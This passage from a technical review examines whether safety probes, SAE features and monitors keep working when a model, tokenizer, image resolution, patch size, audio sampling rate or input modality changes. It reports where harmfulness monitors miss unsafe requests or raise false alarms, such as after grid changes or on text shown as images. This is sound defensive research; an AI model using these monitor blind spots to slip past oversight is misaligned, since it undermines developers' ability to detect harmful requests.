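Step 5 of the procedure deals with this by scoring harmless prompts on the new model and setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of them exceed it. This needs no harmful examples, but the harmless ones must resemble the prompts the monitor will receive. Alpman and Altun first used the harmless half of a prompt-injection dataset. The resulting threshold produced false alarms on 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions like "How can I kill a Python process?". A native probe calibrated the same way produced false alarms on 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of prompts, not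 the transfer.

They then calibrated on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and tested on the other half. The median false-alarm rate was 5.0%, as expected for any probe whose calibration and test prompts come from the same source. But with only 125 calibration prompts, about six determine the threshold, and the rate exceeded 10% in one split out of 20.

With false alarms fixed near 5%, the probes differed in how many unsafe requests they caught:

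| Probe | Unsafe requests caught |
|---|---|
| Native, difference of means | 86% |
| Transferred, difference of means | 81% |
| Native, logistic | 81% |
| Transferred, logistic | 51% |

The two transferred probes differ by only about 0.06 in AUROC, but one misses about 19% of unsafe requests and the other about half.

A threshold that works for one kind of prompt can fail for another, even with the same model. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

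### What a few labels can do

Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model whenever the original labelled texts are available, because retraining takes little compute and usually works better than transfer. Transfer is for cases where the texts have been deleted, can't leave another organisation or belong to a vendor.

They also measured how many labelled examples a native probe needs to match a transferred one. It took at most 4 for XSTest, about 19 for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for maths problems. A second analysis gave 28 for harmful requests and 13 for TruthfulQA, so these numbers are approximate. Even so, someone who can label 100 prompts has little reason to move a probe for any of these tasks. Training on a few labels while keeping the result close to the transferred probe clearly helped on only one of the four tasks.

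A developer who has the same probe on several older models can rotate each version into the new model and average them, without using any labels. On the three tasks with room for improvement, this closed 38 to 46% of the gap to a native probe. Moving a probe through an intermediate model usually worked almost as well as moving it directly, but in the worst case less than half of the signal survived. A developer who upgrades repeatedly should therefore keep the original model's activations for a fixed set of sentences, and use them to align each new model directly with the original.

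## Changing image resolution, patch size or audio sampling rate

A new tokenizer moves the boundaries between tokens in a text but keeps every character. Enlarging a photograph or raising the sampling rate of a recording also changes what each unit contains. In many models a patch is 16 pixels wide whatever the size of the picture, so enlarging a photograph produces more patches, each covering a smaller piece of the scene. Similarly, if an audio model turns every 320 samples into a frame, raising the sampling rate produces more frames, each covering less time.

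In most of the experiments below, the model's weights stay the same and only the input changes, so a probe trained on the old activations can still be applied to the new ones. If it predicts the property poorly, only a native probe, or another readout trained on the new activations, can show whether those activations still contain the property.

### The same photograph in more patches

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. At 448 × 448 pixels, the same photograph makes 28 × 28 = 784 patches, each covering a quarter as much of the scene as before, and at 896 × 896 it makes 3,136. Many models also add a class token, an extra position that corresponds to no patch and is used to summarize the whole image.

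Changing an image's resolution can change the number of activation vectors without changing their length. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) describes a probing experiment on LLaVA-OneVision, which turns images about 384, 769 and 1,155 pixels wide into 2,187, 7,290 and 12,393 vectors, respectively, of 1,152 numbers each. Averaging reduces each set to a single vector of the same length. A probe on the average therefore returns a score at any image size and raises no error when the size changes.

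Mean pooling copes better with a finer grid of patches than with a new tokenizer, because the grid becomes finer everywhere at once. Suppose an object fills 4 of 196 patches, each of which scores 5, and all other patches score 0. The mean is 20/196 ≈ 0.10. At 448 pixels the object fills 16 of 784 patches, and the mean is 80/784, the same number. The maximum is also still 5, but false alarms become more likely. If one harmless patch in 1,000 crosses the threshold by chance, independently of the others, a harmless image raises the alarm 18% of the time with 196 patches and 54% of the time with 784. (Neighbouring patches resemble one another, so the real increase would be smaller.)

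This arithmetic assumes that each patch scores as it did before, which is doubtful because a patch that used to contain a whole eye may now contain only a corner of it.

Positions change too. The original vision transformers learn one vector for each position in the grid and add it to the patch's starting vector. A table of 14 × 14 vectors has no entries for a 28 × 28 grid, so the software interpolates between the old vectors. With the usual bilinear method, the second patch in a row gets three parts of the old first vector and one part of the old second, and the third patch gets the reverse. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* that recent models have moved to rotary encoding, which needs no such table.

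### Attention spread over more patches

Attention gives every position a weighted average of information from all positions. If position j has the score s_j, its weight is

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one of 197 positions holds half the weight and the other 196 have equal scores. Its lead over them must be g = ln 196 ≈ 5.28, because then the odds, e^g/196, are 1. If the image grows to 896 pixels and the scores stay the same, 3,136 positions compete with it. The odds drop to 196/3,136 = 1/16 and its weight to 6%.

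In November, Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, measured this dilution in public vision transformers and tested a remedy that needs no training. It multiplies every attention score by

λ = ln N / ln N_tr

where N is the number of positions now and N_tr the number in training. At 896 pixels λ is 8.05/5.28 = 1.52. The lead in the example grows to about 8.04, and since e^8.04 is about 3,100, the position gets almost exactly half the weight again.

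Spreading attention over more patches does no harm by itself. If enlarging an image simply replaced each patch with 16 identical copies, each part of the scene would keep its total attention weight. Only positions that aren't copied, such as the class token and registers (extra positions that some models use as storage), would lose attention.

Bruce ran eleven classifiers, without changing their weights or output layers, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the results for five of them on images that software had enlarged from 224 to 896 pixels.

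| Model | Accuracy at 224 pixels | At 896 pixels | At 896 pixels, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 31.3% | 53.2% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 59.7% | 67.1% |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8% | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1% | 46.3% | 45.6% |
| RoPE ViT-S | 81.2% | 24.3% | 37.5% |

The enlarged images contain the same information as the small ones, so the whole loss arises inside the network. Real detail helps only somewhat, with DeiT-S reaching 41.2% when the 896-pixel images came from the larger original photographs. Interpolated position tables can't be the main cause, since RoPE ViT-S uses rotary positions and lost the most.

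Rescaling helped ten of the eleven models on enlarged images and all eleven on resized originals, but the median recovery was only 23% of the lost accuracy in the first case and 33% in the second. The right multiplier also varies. For AugReg2 ViT-B, a multiplier of 1.2, chosen with labelled images, raised accuracy on other images from 46.6% to 52.8%, while λ left it at 46.6%.

Small increases in image size are often harmless. Seven of the eleven models did better with about twice as many patches than at their training resolution, even without rescaling. Training crops magnify objects, so a somewhat larger test image brings objects closer to the size they had in training.

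Rescaling can't be relied on to restore the old activations for a probe on a middle layer. In small models trained for the purpose, it improved accuracy but moved the class token's attention further from its pattern at 224 pixels in all nine. Bruce leaves open why rescaling helps beyond countering the dilution.

### More patches of the same size

Enlarging an image changes both the number of patches and how much of the scene each patch covers. In *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of patches. They kept the image at 224 pixels but started a new 16-pixel patch at every pixel instead of every sixteenth, which multiplies the number of patches by 256 and makes neighbouring patches overlap almost completely. They did not change the weights or the output layer.

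DeiT-S fell from 79.87% to 70.03%. The researchers then restored the class token's share of attention by adding

d = ln(n / n_ref)

to its score, where n is the new number of patches and n_ref the number in training. Accuracy returned to 79.97%. Without the correction, the six supervised classifiers lost between 1.0 and 9.8 points. With it, five of them matched or slightly exceeded their original accuracy and the sixth stayed 0.6 points below.

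DeiT-S thus lost ten points when the number of patches increased 256-fold, and one formula can recover all of them. It lost 49 points in Bruce's experiment, where the number increased only 16-fold. The most likely reason for the difference is that each of Bruce's patches contains a smaller piece of the scene, although the patches' positions changed as well. Overlapping patches are also nearly copies of one another, and the correction is exact for copies. Bruce tried a similar correction on enlarged images in seven models. It raised the score of AugReg2 ViT-B by 19.6 points and those of three others by 3.2 to 16.4, but lowered the remaining three by 1.5 to 2.2.

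Kubaty and colleagues got the best accuracy, 80.60% with DeiT-S, by dividing the overlapping patches into 256 ordinary grids, each shifted by a few pixels. A patch exchanges information only with its own grid and with a class token that all the grids share. This could help interpretability because each patch is surrounded by the kind of grid the model was trained on. When the researchers also supplied the class token's states from an ordinary run, the activations of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, differed from those of the ordinary run by about one part in a million at the original patch locations. An SAE trained on ordinary patches would give the same features there, and might be able to map a feature at every pixel.

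### When the readout is trained again

The falling accuracies come from output layers trained at one resolution and applied at another. *DINOv2* (2023) reports almost no change in accuracy with new output layers: linear classifiers on the frozen activations of its largest model scored 86.5% with 224-pixel images and 86.7% with 448-pixel images. The researchers also fitted linear classifiers at several resolutions for a model trained only on ImageNet, and found that training the model at 416 pixels for just a short final phase was almost as good as training it at 416 pixels throughout.

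*DINOv3* (2025) describes a similar phase for a model first trained at 256 pixels. The model then trained for 10,000 more steps on large crops of 512 or 768 pixels together with small ones of 112 to 336. Afterwards, linear classification accuracy on ImageNet was fairly stable across resolutions. On ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, the extra phase slightly lowered accuracy at low resolutions and raised it at high ones.

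The DINO encoders had trained on large images, while most of Bruce's classifiers had trained at 224 pixels. These comparisons therefore don't prove that information survives a change of resolution and only the readout fails, although that can happen. DINOv2 trained at up to 518 pixels, so 448 was within its training range. Bruce's measurements of DINOv2's registers suggest how much training resolution matters. The registers' share of attention hardly changed between 224 and 336 pixels, but it fell several times as fast above 518 pixels.

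Other encoders do worse at high resolution even with a newly fitted readout. *A Novel Benchmark for Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation* (2024) tests how well models learn to outline objects of a new category from a few examples. Larger images improved results with DINOv2 but worsened them with CLIP and MAE, which were both trained at 224 pixels. Architecture can also matter. Song and colleagues compared frozen encoders at resolutions from 256 to 768 pixels and found that their own design improved with resolution, while Perceiver IO, which compresses the image into a fixed number of internal vectors, got worse.

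The missing experiment is to run DeiT-S on 896-pixel images, train a new linear classifier on its frozen activations, and compare the classifier's accuracy with the original output layer's 31%. Accuracy near 80% would mean that the categories are as readable as before but in different directions, while accuracy near 31% would mean that the network no longer extracts them.

Even native readouts depend on resolution enough to change a comparison. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests encoders for blood-cell images, using one image collection as the source and another as the target. One family, DinoBloom, has 224 in the name of its published weights but a default of 518 in its configuration. The paper reports that moving from 224 to 518 pixels raised the largest DinoBloom model's score from 0.559 to 0.628, where 1 is perfect, and would lift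 it from tenth of 15 encoders to a middle rank. The two smaller models gained 0.054 and 0.023. Anyone comparing an old probe with a native one therefore needs to know which resolution the software used for each.

### Changing the patch size

Older work varies the patch size and keeps the image the same. *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) divides 240×240-pixel images into patches 8 to 48 pixels wide, which gives 900 to 25 patches per image. Unlike shrinking the image, changing the patch size removes no information from it.

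The model does need new weights for its first step, because each entry of a patch's starting vector is a dot product w·x between the patch's pixels x and a list of weights w of the same length. If software doubles the width of both the patch and the weights, four times as many products go into the sum, and the result is about four times too large. Beyer and colleagues solve this exactly. Let the matrix B enlarge a patch from x to Bx. They look for new weights ŵ that satisfy ŵ·(Bx) = w·x for every patch, and find

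ŵ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹w

since xᵀBᵀB(BᵀB)⁻¹w = xᵀw. If enlarging just repeats each pixel four times, BᵀB is four times the identity matrix, and ŵ is the enlarged w divided by four.

They tested this on an ordinary vision transformer by enlarging the image and its patches together. The number of patches stayed at 784, each covered the same part of the scene, and accuracy hardly changed. Extra pixels inside a patch therefore do little harm if the weights are set correctly. But when the same image was divided into larger or smaller patches, two ordinary models lost accuracy rapidly as the patch size moved away from the one used in training.

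FlexiViT itself avoids this loss because its patch size varies at random during training. A single set of weights matched a model trained only on 16-pixel patches and another trained only on 30-pixel patches, each at its own patch size.

Beyer and colleagues then used CKA to compare FlexiViT's activations across patch sizes. The patch activations were similar in the early layers, diverged in block 6 and converged again in the last block. The class token's activations stayed aligned throughout. A probe on patches in the later middle layers is therefore more likely to be affected by a change of patch size than one on the class token or the final layer. But CKA ignores rotations, so it can't show that a probe trained at one patch size would work at another, even there. FlexiViT's stable accuracy is better evidence that a final-layer probe would transfer, because the model uses the same output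 layer for every patch size. However, FlexiViT was trained with varying patch sizes, and ordinary vision transformers may not behave the same way at any layer.

### One pixel that changes the grid

Current vision-language models accept images of many sizes and choose a grid to fit, but the grid can only change in whole steps. For example, software might round each side of an image to the nearest multiple of 32 pixels and make one unit from each 32-pixel square. It would shrink an image 1,024 pixels wide and 1,007 high to a height of 992 and divide it into 32 × 31 = 992 units. If the image were one pixel higher, the software would stretch it to a height of 1,024 and divide it into 1,024 units, each covering a slightly different part of the picture than before. Other models cut large images into tiles, and one pixel can change the number of tiles.

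Lin, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) studied these jumps in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, using seven models and four sets of questions about photographs, documents and charts. For each image, they made two versions that differed by one pixel in height or width and fell on opposite sides of such a boundary. As a control, they made two nearby versions that also differed by one pixel but shared a grid. On average, crossing a boundary switched answers between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often than the control did.

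The images in each crossing pair differ in their pixels as well as their grids, so the researchers tested the two effects separately in four models. They forced the same image through both grids, and both images through the same grid. Changing the grid changed the answer more often than changing the image did, by 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Using one grid for both images made the answers more consistent in all four models, but not always more accurate.

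The next experiment by Lin and colleagues is more directly relevant to probes. They collected 300 errors that disappeared when only the grid changed. They kept the visual input that had produced the wrong answer and told the model which part of the image to read. In 178 cases (59.3%), it transcribed the relevant text completely. The information had therefore reached the language model, but the model hadn't used it to answer the question.

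To find where the models failed to use the information, they blocked attention to the relevant part of the image in one of the four, LLaVA-NeXT. The percentages show how often this changed the output, minus how often blocking another part of the same size did.

| Grid | Answering the question | Reading the text when told where |
|---|---|---|
| The one that gave a correct answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
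| The one that gave a wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

Under the wrong-answer grid, the answer depended much less on the relevant region, but guided reading depended on it as much as before. After a change of grid, a probe on the image positions might therefore still detect a piece of text that a probe at the end of the prompt misses, because the model did not carry the information forward. The study trained no probes, so this is a prediction.

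It also shows that testing a few image sizes may reveal little, because a monitor can pass at 1,000 and 1,100 pixels and still change its classification at a boundary between them.

### Sampling rates

HuBERT, a widely used speech model, passes the raw waveform through seven layers of filters that shorten it by factors of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, producing about one frame for every 320 samples. At 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), 320 samples last 20 milliseconds. In a 48 kHz recording fed in unchanged, they last 6.7 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech produce about 1,500 frames instead of 500. The model has no information about the sampling rate, so it receives the same input as it would from a 16 kHz recording of the speech slowed to a third of its speed, with every pitch at a third of its original frequency.

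In *MSR-HuBERT* (March 2026), Huang, Ge and colleagues measured the damage from changing the sampling rate. They pretrained HuBERT on 16 kHz audio, froze it and trained a small speech recogniser on its activations. Each row of the table uses a different collection of recordings, so error rates are comparable only within a row.

| Original sampling rate | Frame length if unchanged | Word errors, resampled to 16 kHz | Word errors, unchanged |
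|---|---|---|---|
| 22.05 kHz | 14.5 ms | 3.15% | 4.47% |
| 24 kHz | 13.3 ms | 6.59% | 15.61% |
| 48 kHz | 6.7 ms | 5.61% | 38.18% |

Each condition used a new recogniser, trained and tested on recordings at the same sampling rate. The 38.18% error is therefore that of a native readout, in the terms used for probes. Retraining the readout did not fix the mismatch, so the problem is in what frozen HuBERT computes from input at the mismatched rate. A 48 kHz file contains everything in its 16 kHz version, so the recordings were not missing any information.

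For speech content, the remedy is to resample the audio to 16 kHz. This removes frequencies above 8 kHz, so a monitor for a sound in that range could not detect it. MSR-HuBERT keeps those frequencies by giving each sampling rate its own stack of filters. The 48 kHz stack reduces the signal 960-fold, so it still produces one output every 20 milliseconds. All four stacks feed the same transformer.

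With this design, the error rate on 48 kHz recordings was 5.83%, close to the 5.61% from resampling. A vocoder, which turns activations back into sound, also rebuilt the 48 kHz speech better, with an intelligibility score of 85.8 against 82.5 for the resampled version. Huang and colleagues also trained one recogniser on recordings at all four rates, and its error rates were between 2.90% and 6.82%. A single readout can therefore work at several sampling rates if it is trained on examples from each. They did not train a readout at one rate and test it at another, as someone reusing an old probe would.

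### Fewer, longer frames

Developers also change the frame rate, as Google did between Gemma 3n and Gemma 4. A long frame seems likely to blur sounds together. English speakers in a standard test set produce about 12 phonemes (distinct speech sounds) per second, so a 160-millisecond frame covers about two.

In June, Gichamba and Busogi (2026) tested that explanation in *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs*. A codec compresses sound into a short sequence of units and then rebuilds the sound from them. They trained two sets of codecs, with a separate codec for each frame rate. One set was trained on the standard 0.38-second clips and the other on 19-frame clips, whose duration depended on the frame rate. They then ran a speech recogniser on the rebuilt speech.

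| Frames per second | Frame length | Word errors, 0.38-second clips | Word errors, 19-frame clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 5.38% | 5.38% |
| 12.5 | 80 ms | 10.62% | 7.17% |
| 6.25 | 160 ms | 107.40% | 15.37% |
| 3.125 | 320 ms | not tested | 29.36% |

The rate can exceed 100% because invented words also count as errors. At 6.25 frames per second, a 0.38-second clip contains only two whole frames, so the codec got almost no training in joining one frame to the next. Training on longer clips removed most of the collapse, although each frame still contained as many phonemes. Some of the improvement may come from the extra audio, since each long clip holds eight times as much.

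Errors still rise steadily as frames get longer, so the number of phonemes per frame does matter, but the sudden failure at 6.25 had another cause. Similarly, if a model with a lower frame rate lacks a feature for a speech sound, the longer frames may be the reason, but so may the smaller number of frames in each training example. Lowering the frame rate without lengthening the clips changes both. The study doesn't show how a fixed probe would perform, since each frame rate had its own encoder and decoder.

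### SAE features and probes

The results so far concern classifiers, models' answers and speech recognition. Few studies, if any, seem to have directly tested SAE features or concept probes on the same images at several resolutions, and none of the audio studies here tests them across sampling rates.

In the closest work on sound, *AudioSAE* (February 2026), Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of HuBERT and of the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or single phonemes, and two HuBERT features marked the beginning and end of speech. The researchers tested how well features reappeared across random seeds, layers, datasets and models, but not across sampling rates.

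Two features counted as the same if both fired on more than half of the frames where at least one did. This is the Jaccard index again, but it compares the frames on which two features fire instead of the features that fire at two positions. On recorded speech, the share of HuBERT's 6,144 features that had a match between two seeds was 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. The paper's summary that over half of the features are consistent holds for only two of these five layers. In layer 12, the share was 37% on music and 30% on other sounds.

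Only 180 of the 6,144 features (3%) in layer 12 matched between HuBERT and Whisper. Both models produce 50 frames per second, so frame rate can't explain the mismatch. Aparin and colleagues attribute it to differences in training data and objectives. Finding few shared features between two speech models with different frame rates would therefore be weak evidence that the frame rate was responsible.

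When one model runs at two sampling rates, its frames don't correspond one to one, so features have to be compared over stretches of time. Three 6.7-millisecond frames cover one 20-millisecond frame, and a feature could count as active in that stretch if it fires in any of the three. That rule gives the feature three chances to fire in the shorter frames, so the baseline has to apply the same rule to randomly paired stretches.

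When an image is enlarged from 224 to 448 pixels, each original patch corresponds to a block of four new ones. Shifting the image by half a patch without resizing it is a useful control because, like retokenization, it moves the boundaries without changing the scale. If a feature for eyes changes as much after the shift as after the enlargement, it is sensitive to where the boundaries fall and not particularly to resolution.

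The most common kind of SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest entries of z. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains one of these for each layer of a vision transformer. Because the number of active features is the same for familiar activations and for those unlike any in the training data, it can't reveal a problem at a new resolution. Reconstruction error is more informative. If it rises sharply at the new resolution, the activations have moved away from what the dictionary can represent, and the feature readings are less trustworthy. A low error is weaker evidence, because an activation can move to a part of the space that the dictionary reconstructs well but where the features fire for other reasons.

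## The same content as text, image or speech

A photograph is still an image after its resolution changes, but a written description of a dog and a picture of it share no input units. A probe or SAE trained on text will still run on the picture if both inputs become activations in the same language model.

### How an adapter puts an image into a language model

Most vision-language models have the three parts described in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026): a vision encoder, a connector (or adapter) and a language model. The encoder turns each patch i into a vector v_i, and the simplest kind of adapter computes

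e_i = Pv_i + p

The language model receives e_i in place of a text token's starting vector, and image and text positions then pass through the same layers.

Developers train P and p so that the language model produces the right captions and answers. Later layers must be able to use the vector for an image patch of a dog, but that vector doesn't have to resemble the starting vector for the word "dog".

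### Text features on photographs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, applied SAEs trained on text to the activations of PaliGemma 2, a Google model that adds vision to Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on the resulting features to recognise everyday objects, flowers and Indian dishes, and report promising results. But the classifiers learned from labelled images, so their success shows only that the features preserve visual information. A classifier can use any feature that fires consistently on images of roses, even if that feature represents something unrelated in text.

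Their second analysis tests meaning more directly. In a smaller vision-language model built on Gemma, they looked up the labels of the features that fired most often on each category of photograph. The table gives each category's top feature and how many of 100 photographs it fired on.

| Layer | Dolphins | Skyscrapers | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Real estate listings (11) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
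| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna and habitats (77) | Buildings and structures (87) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

Most of the early features are irrelevant, but most of the later ones are apt. The researchers discarded any feature that fired on more than 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs, so the match isn't due to features that fire on everything. The marine feature in layer 10 therefore fired on at most 912 of the 9,900 photographs without dolphins, or about 9%.

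*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found a similar overlap in LLaVA 1.5, another adapter-based model. For most of the object classes examined, the top 1% of SAE features for the class's text shared some features with the top 1% for its images, though the paper presents this as a preliminary, qualitative result.

### The layer where images start to resemble text

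Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the change from layer to layer. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B through a linear adapter and trained only the adapter. Because the language model stayed the same, its existing text SAEs fitted it as well as before, and any mismatch had to come from the image activations.

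At every layer, they measured how well the SAE reconstructed the image activations, how many features were active, and whether a feature's label described the picture. For the third measure, they removed very common features, took the three strongest of the rest across all image positions, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the image. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the SAE reconstructed image activations poorly, so its feature readings there are not very reliable.

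Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late convergence in two Gemma 2 models but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where reconstruction stayed poor and labels rarely matched at any layer. Yet with the same image encoder, DINOv2, the Llama model and the smaller Gemma model both scored 76.6% on a test for hallucinated objects, so a language model can evidently use visual information that its text SAE doesn't capture.

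Kravets and colleagues then trained the adapter to produce activations that the text SAE could reconstruct well. They added the SAE's reconstruction error on image activations in the first five layers to the usual training loss, and kept the language model and its SAEs frozen. Image activations now resembled text activations from the first layer onward, in both Llama and Gemma. Good reconstruction is expected because the training rewarded it, but the rate of matching labels also tripled on average for Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2. The rate was 63% on ordinary images and 58% on a mixture of sketches, paintings, clip art and infographics.

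That small drop is encouraging because a concept may not have a single direction even within one vision encoder. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) found that concept directions are often fragmented across very different kinds of image, though less so in newer encoders.

A feature with a matching label can still fire in the wrong part of an image. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, an object's feature fired most strongly inside the object 93% of the time. With CLIP, the figure was only 20%, so a feature for cats might fire on the wall behind the cat. This makes little difference if a monitor only takes the maximum over an image, but it is a serious problem if the monitor has to show a reviewer what caused the alarm.

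### Features that fire for only one modality

CLIP itself connects text and images differently. It has one encoder for each, and training gives matching images and captions similar output vectors. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and three other vision-language models for captioned photographs. For each feature they computed

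m = (mean activation on images) / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

A feature that both modalities activate equally has m = 0.5. Most features had values close to 0 or 1, meaning they responded mainly to one modality, and this was especially true of the features that contributed most to reconstruction. The choice of random seed probably doesn't explain this pattern. In SigLIP2, one of the four models, dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.92 over the 512 most active features, though only 0.16 over all 4,096.

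Many of these one-sided features nevertheless have directions that barely distinguish images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's cut-off. Suppose a feature's raw score averages 2.1 on captions about surfing and 1.9 on photographs of surfing, with little variation, and the SAE sets everything below 2 to zero. The feature will fire on most captions and few photographs. A probe along the same direction with a threshold of 1 would detect both.

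If a text feature does not activate on an image, that is therefore weak evidence that its direction no longer represents the concept. Before discarding the feature, a researcher should check whether its raw scores still rank relevant images above irrelevant ones.

The same study also looks for separate text and image features that work as a pair. It gives each pair a bridge score, which is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions multiplied by how strongly they fire together on matching images and captions. A visual feature for surfboards had high scores with a group of text features. Someone extending a text monitor to images could use this score to find candidate image features, though a high score doesn't show that the two features have the same effect.

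### Drawings made of characters

A language model can also receive a picture as text, without an adapter. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied faces and animals drawn with typed characters (ASCII art) and in SVG, a format that describes a drawing in code, for instance as a list of circles with positions and colours. They removed every comment that named the subject of the drawing or any of its parts.

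In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature fired on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the code for the eye circles in an SVG face. It did not fire on an @ by itself. Enough of the face had to come first, though in one case little more than a forehead was enough.

The order of the code mattered too, because the model reads from beginning to end. In one human-drawn dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature fired. The feature appeared when the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code, which probably didn't change the visible picture. A test on one drawing can therefore miss a feature that the model applies to drawings. Tarng and colleagues present these as early results from selected examples and report no success rates.

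### Text rendered as pixels

A photographed or rendered sentence contains the same words as the typed one, but the model first has to read them from the image. Models are still worse at this than at processing typed text. Across 18 models, *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 15.2% on text-only questions and 10.5% on questions that come with a picture. Some of the gap remained when separate software transcribed the image first.

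*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in a question with pictures of what they refer to. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one replacement and by about 20 with more. *TokenSwap* also tested the original wording with blank white images of the same size added, so extra input length doesn't explain the loss.

These studies measured models' answers, not their features, but they complicate any test of a probe. If a harmfulness probe scores a threat lower when it is shown as an image than when it is typed, either the model misread the words or the probe failed on words the model read correctly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) separates two similar causes of wrong answers by having the model transcribe the image in one step and solve the task from the transcript in another. A researcher can apply the same design to probes by scoring the typed original, the image, and the model's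 own transcript fed back as text. The probe failed if the transcript scores like the original and the image does not, while a transcript that leaves out the threat shows that the model misread the image.

### Speech

Speech can also take on a text-like form inside a model. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) studied models whose vocabulary contains both speech units and text tokens. The researchers applied the output head to every layer and added up the probability of each kind of token. Speech tokens dominated in layers 0 to 2, text tokens from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last few layers. In the middle layers, the researchers could often decode the word being spoken and, less reliably, the next word and the answer to a question.

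If a probe trained on text also works on speech in such a model, it should do so in those middle layers. This is a prediction, because the experiment measured resemblance to vocabulary tokens and did not test concept probes.

Layers behave differently in a text-to-speech model. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found many features that respond to both text and audio in the early and middle layers, mostly audio features in layers 16 to 20, and mostly text features at the end. A few features in layer 20 responded to the same word in text and in speech. Labels were least reliable for features that respond to both modalities, predicting where they fire with an AUROC of only 0.558, compared with 0.653 for audio features and 0.921 for text features.

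None of these experiments tests a text-trained safety probe on spoken requests. Developers should therefore not assume that such a probe works on speech, even if the model processes speech well.

### Concepts or recovered words

The speech results suggest that features may work across modalities because the model first turns pictures and recordings into words. A feature would then respond to those words as it does to typed ones. On this view, the dolphin feature detects the word "dolphin" inside the network and has no direct connection to the animal's appearance.

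The cloud photographs that Gallifant and colleagues used provide some evidence that a feature firing on images can track a word. The second most common feature in layer 12 had a label about cloud computing and fired on 89 of the 100 photographs. Pictures of the sky don't show anything related to computing, but the word "cloud" is used for both. Another SAE had a feature labelled as the word "cloud" in various contexts, which fired on 80. The cloud-computing label may be too narrow, as labels often are, but a feature for all uses of "cloud" would also be tracking the word.

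The eye feature in drawings fits either explanation. It fires only when the surrounding shapes make a face, whereas a detector for a bare @ or circle would fire without one. But the model may retrieve the word "eye" only after recognising the face.

The difference is sometimes unimportant for a monitor. If a screenshot contains instructions for a bomb, the developer wants a feature that responds to the recovered words. Such a feature is a weaker safeguard against a scene that is hard to name, or a question that is harmless by itself but dangerous when paired with a particular photograph.

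Two experiments could help decide between the explanations. One uses words with two visual meanings. If a feature for the bird called a crane also fires on photographs of construction cranes, it probably tracks the word. The other adapts the method Yang and colleagues used on words split into characters. A researcher would remove the component along the word's output embedding from the image activations in earlier layers, then check whether the feature still fires.

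### Shared responses and shared effects

A feature that responds to both text and images may not have the same effect in both. To test the effect on images, Kravets and colleagues took SAE directions learned from text and subtracted or added them at the image patches that contained an object, such as a cat. They then asked the model to describe the picture, and another model judged whether the description omitted the cat or mentioned the intended replacement instead. The table shows the number of successes among 100 photographs with the DINOv2 encoder. Descriptions that met the test counted as successes even if they also contained invented details.

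| Language model | Ordinary adapter, remove / replace | SAE-constrained adapter, remove / replace |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 / 3 | 96 / 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 / 2 | 92 / 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 1 | 82 / 93 |

With an ordinary adapter, text directions had almost no useful effect on image positions. However, the reported edits cover only the first two or three layers, where image activations don't yet resemble text, so this result is weak evidence about whether edits near layer 18 would work. Text directions did work with the constrained adapter, so the two modalities can share causal directions, at least when training encourages it.

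In one example, Kravets and colleagues added a direction for "dog" to the image patches showing a cat, and the model described a dog on the original couch with the original pillow. When they applied the same edit to the text positions instead, the model described a dog playing in the grass with a cat next to it. This difference is what one would expect if editing the patches changed how the model interpreted the picture, rather than just making it more likely to write "dog", but the example uses only one photograph.

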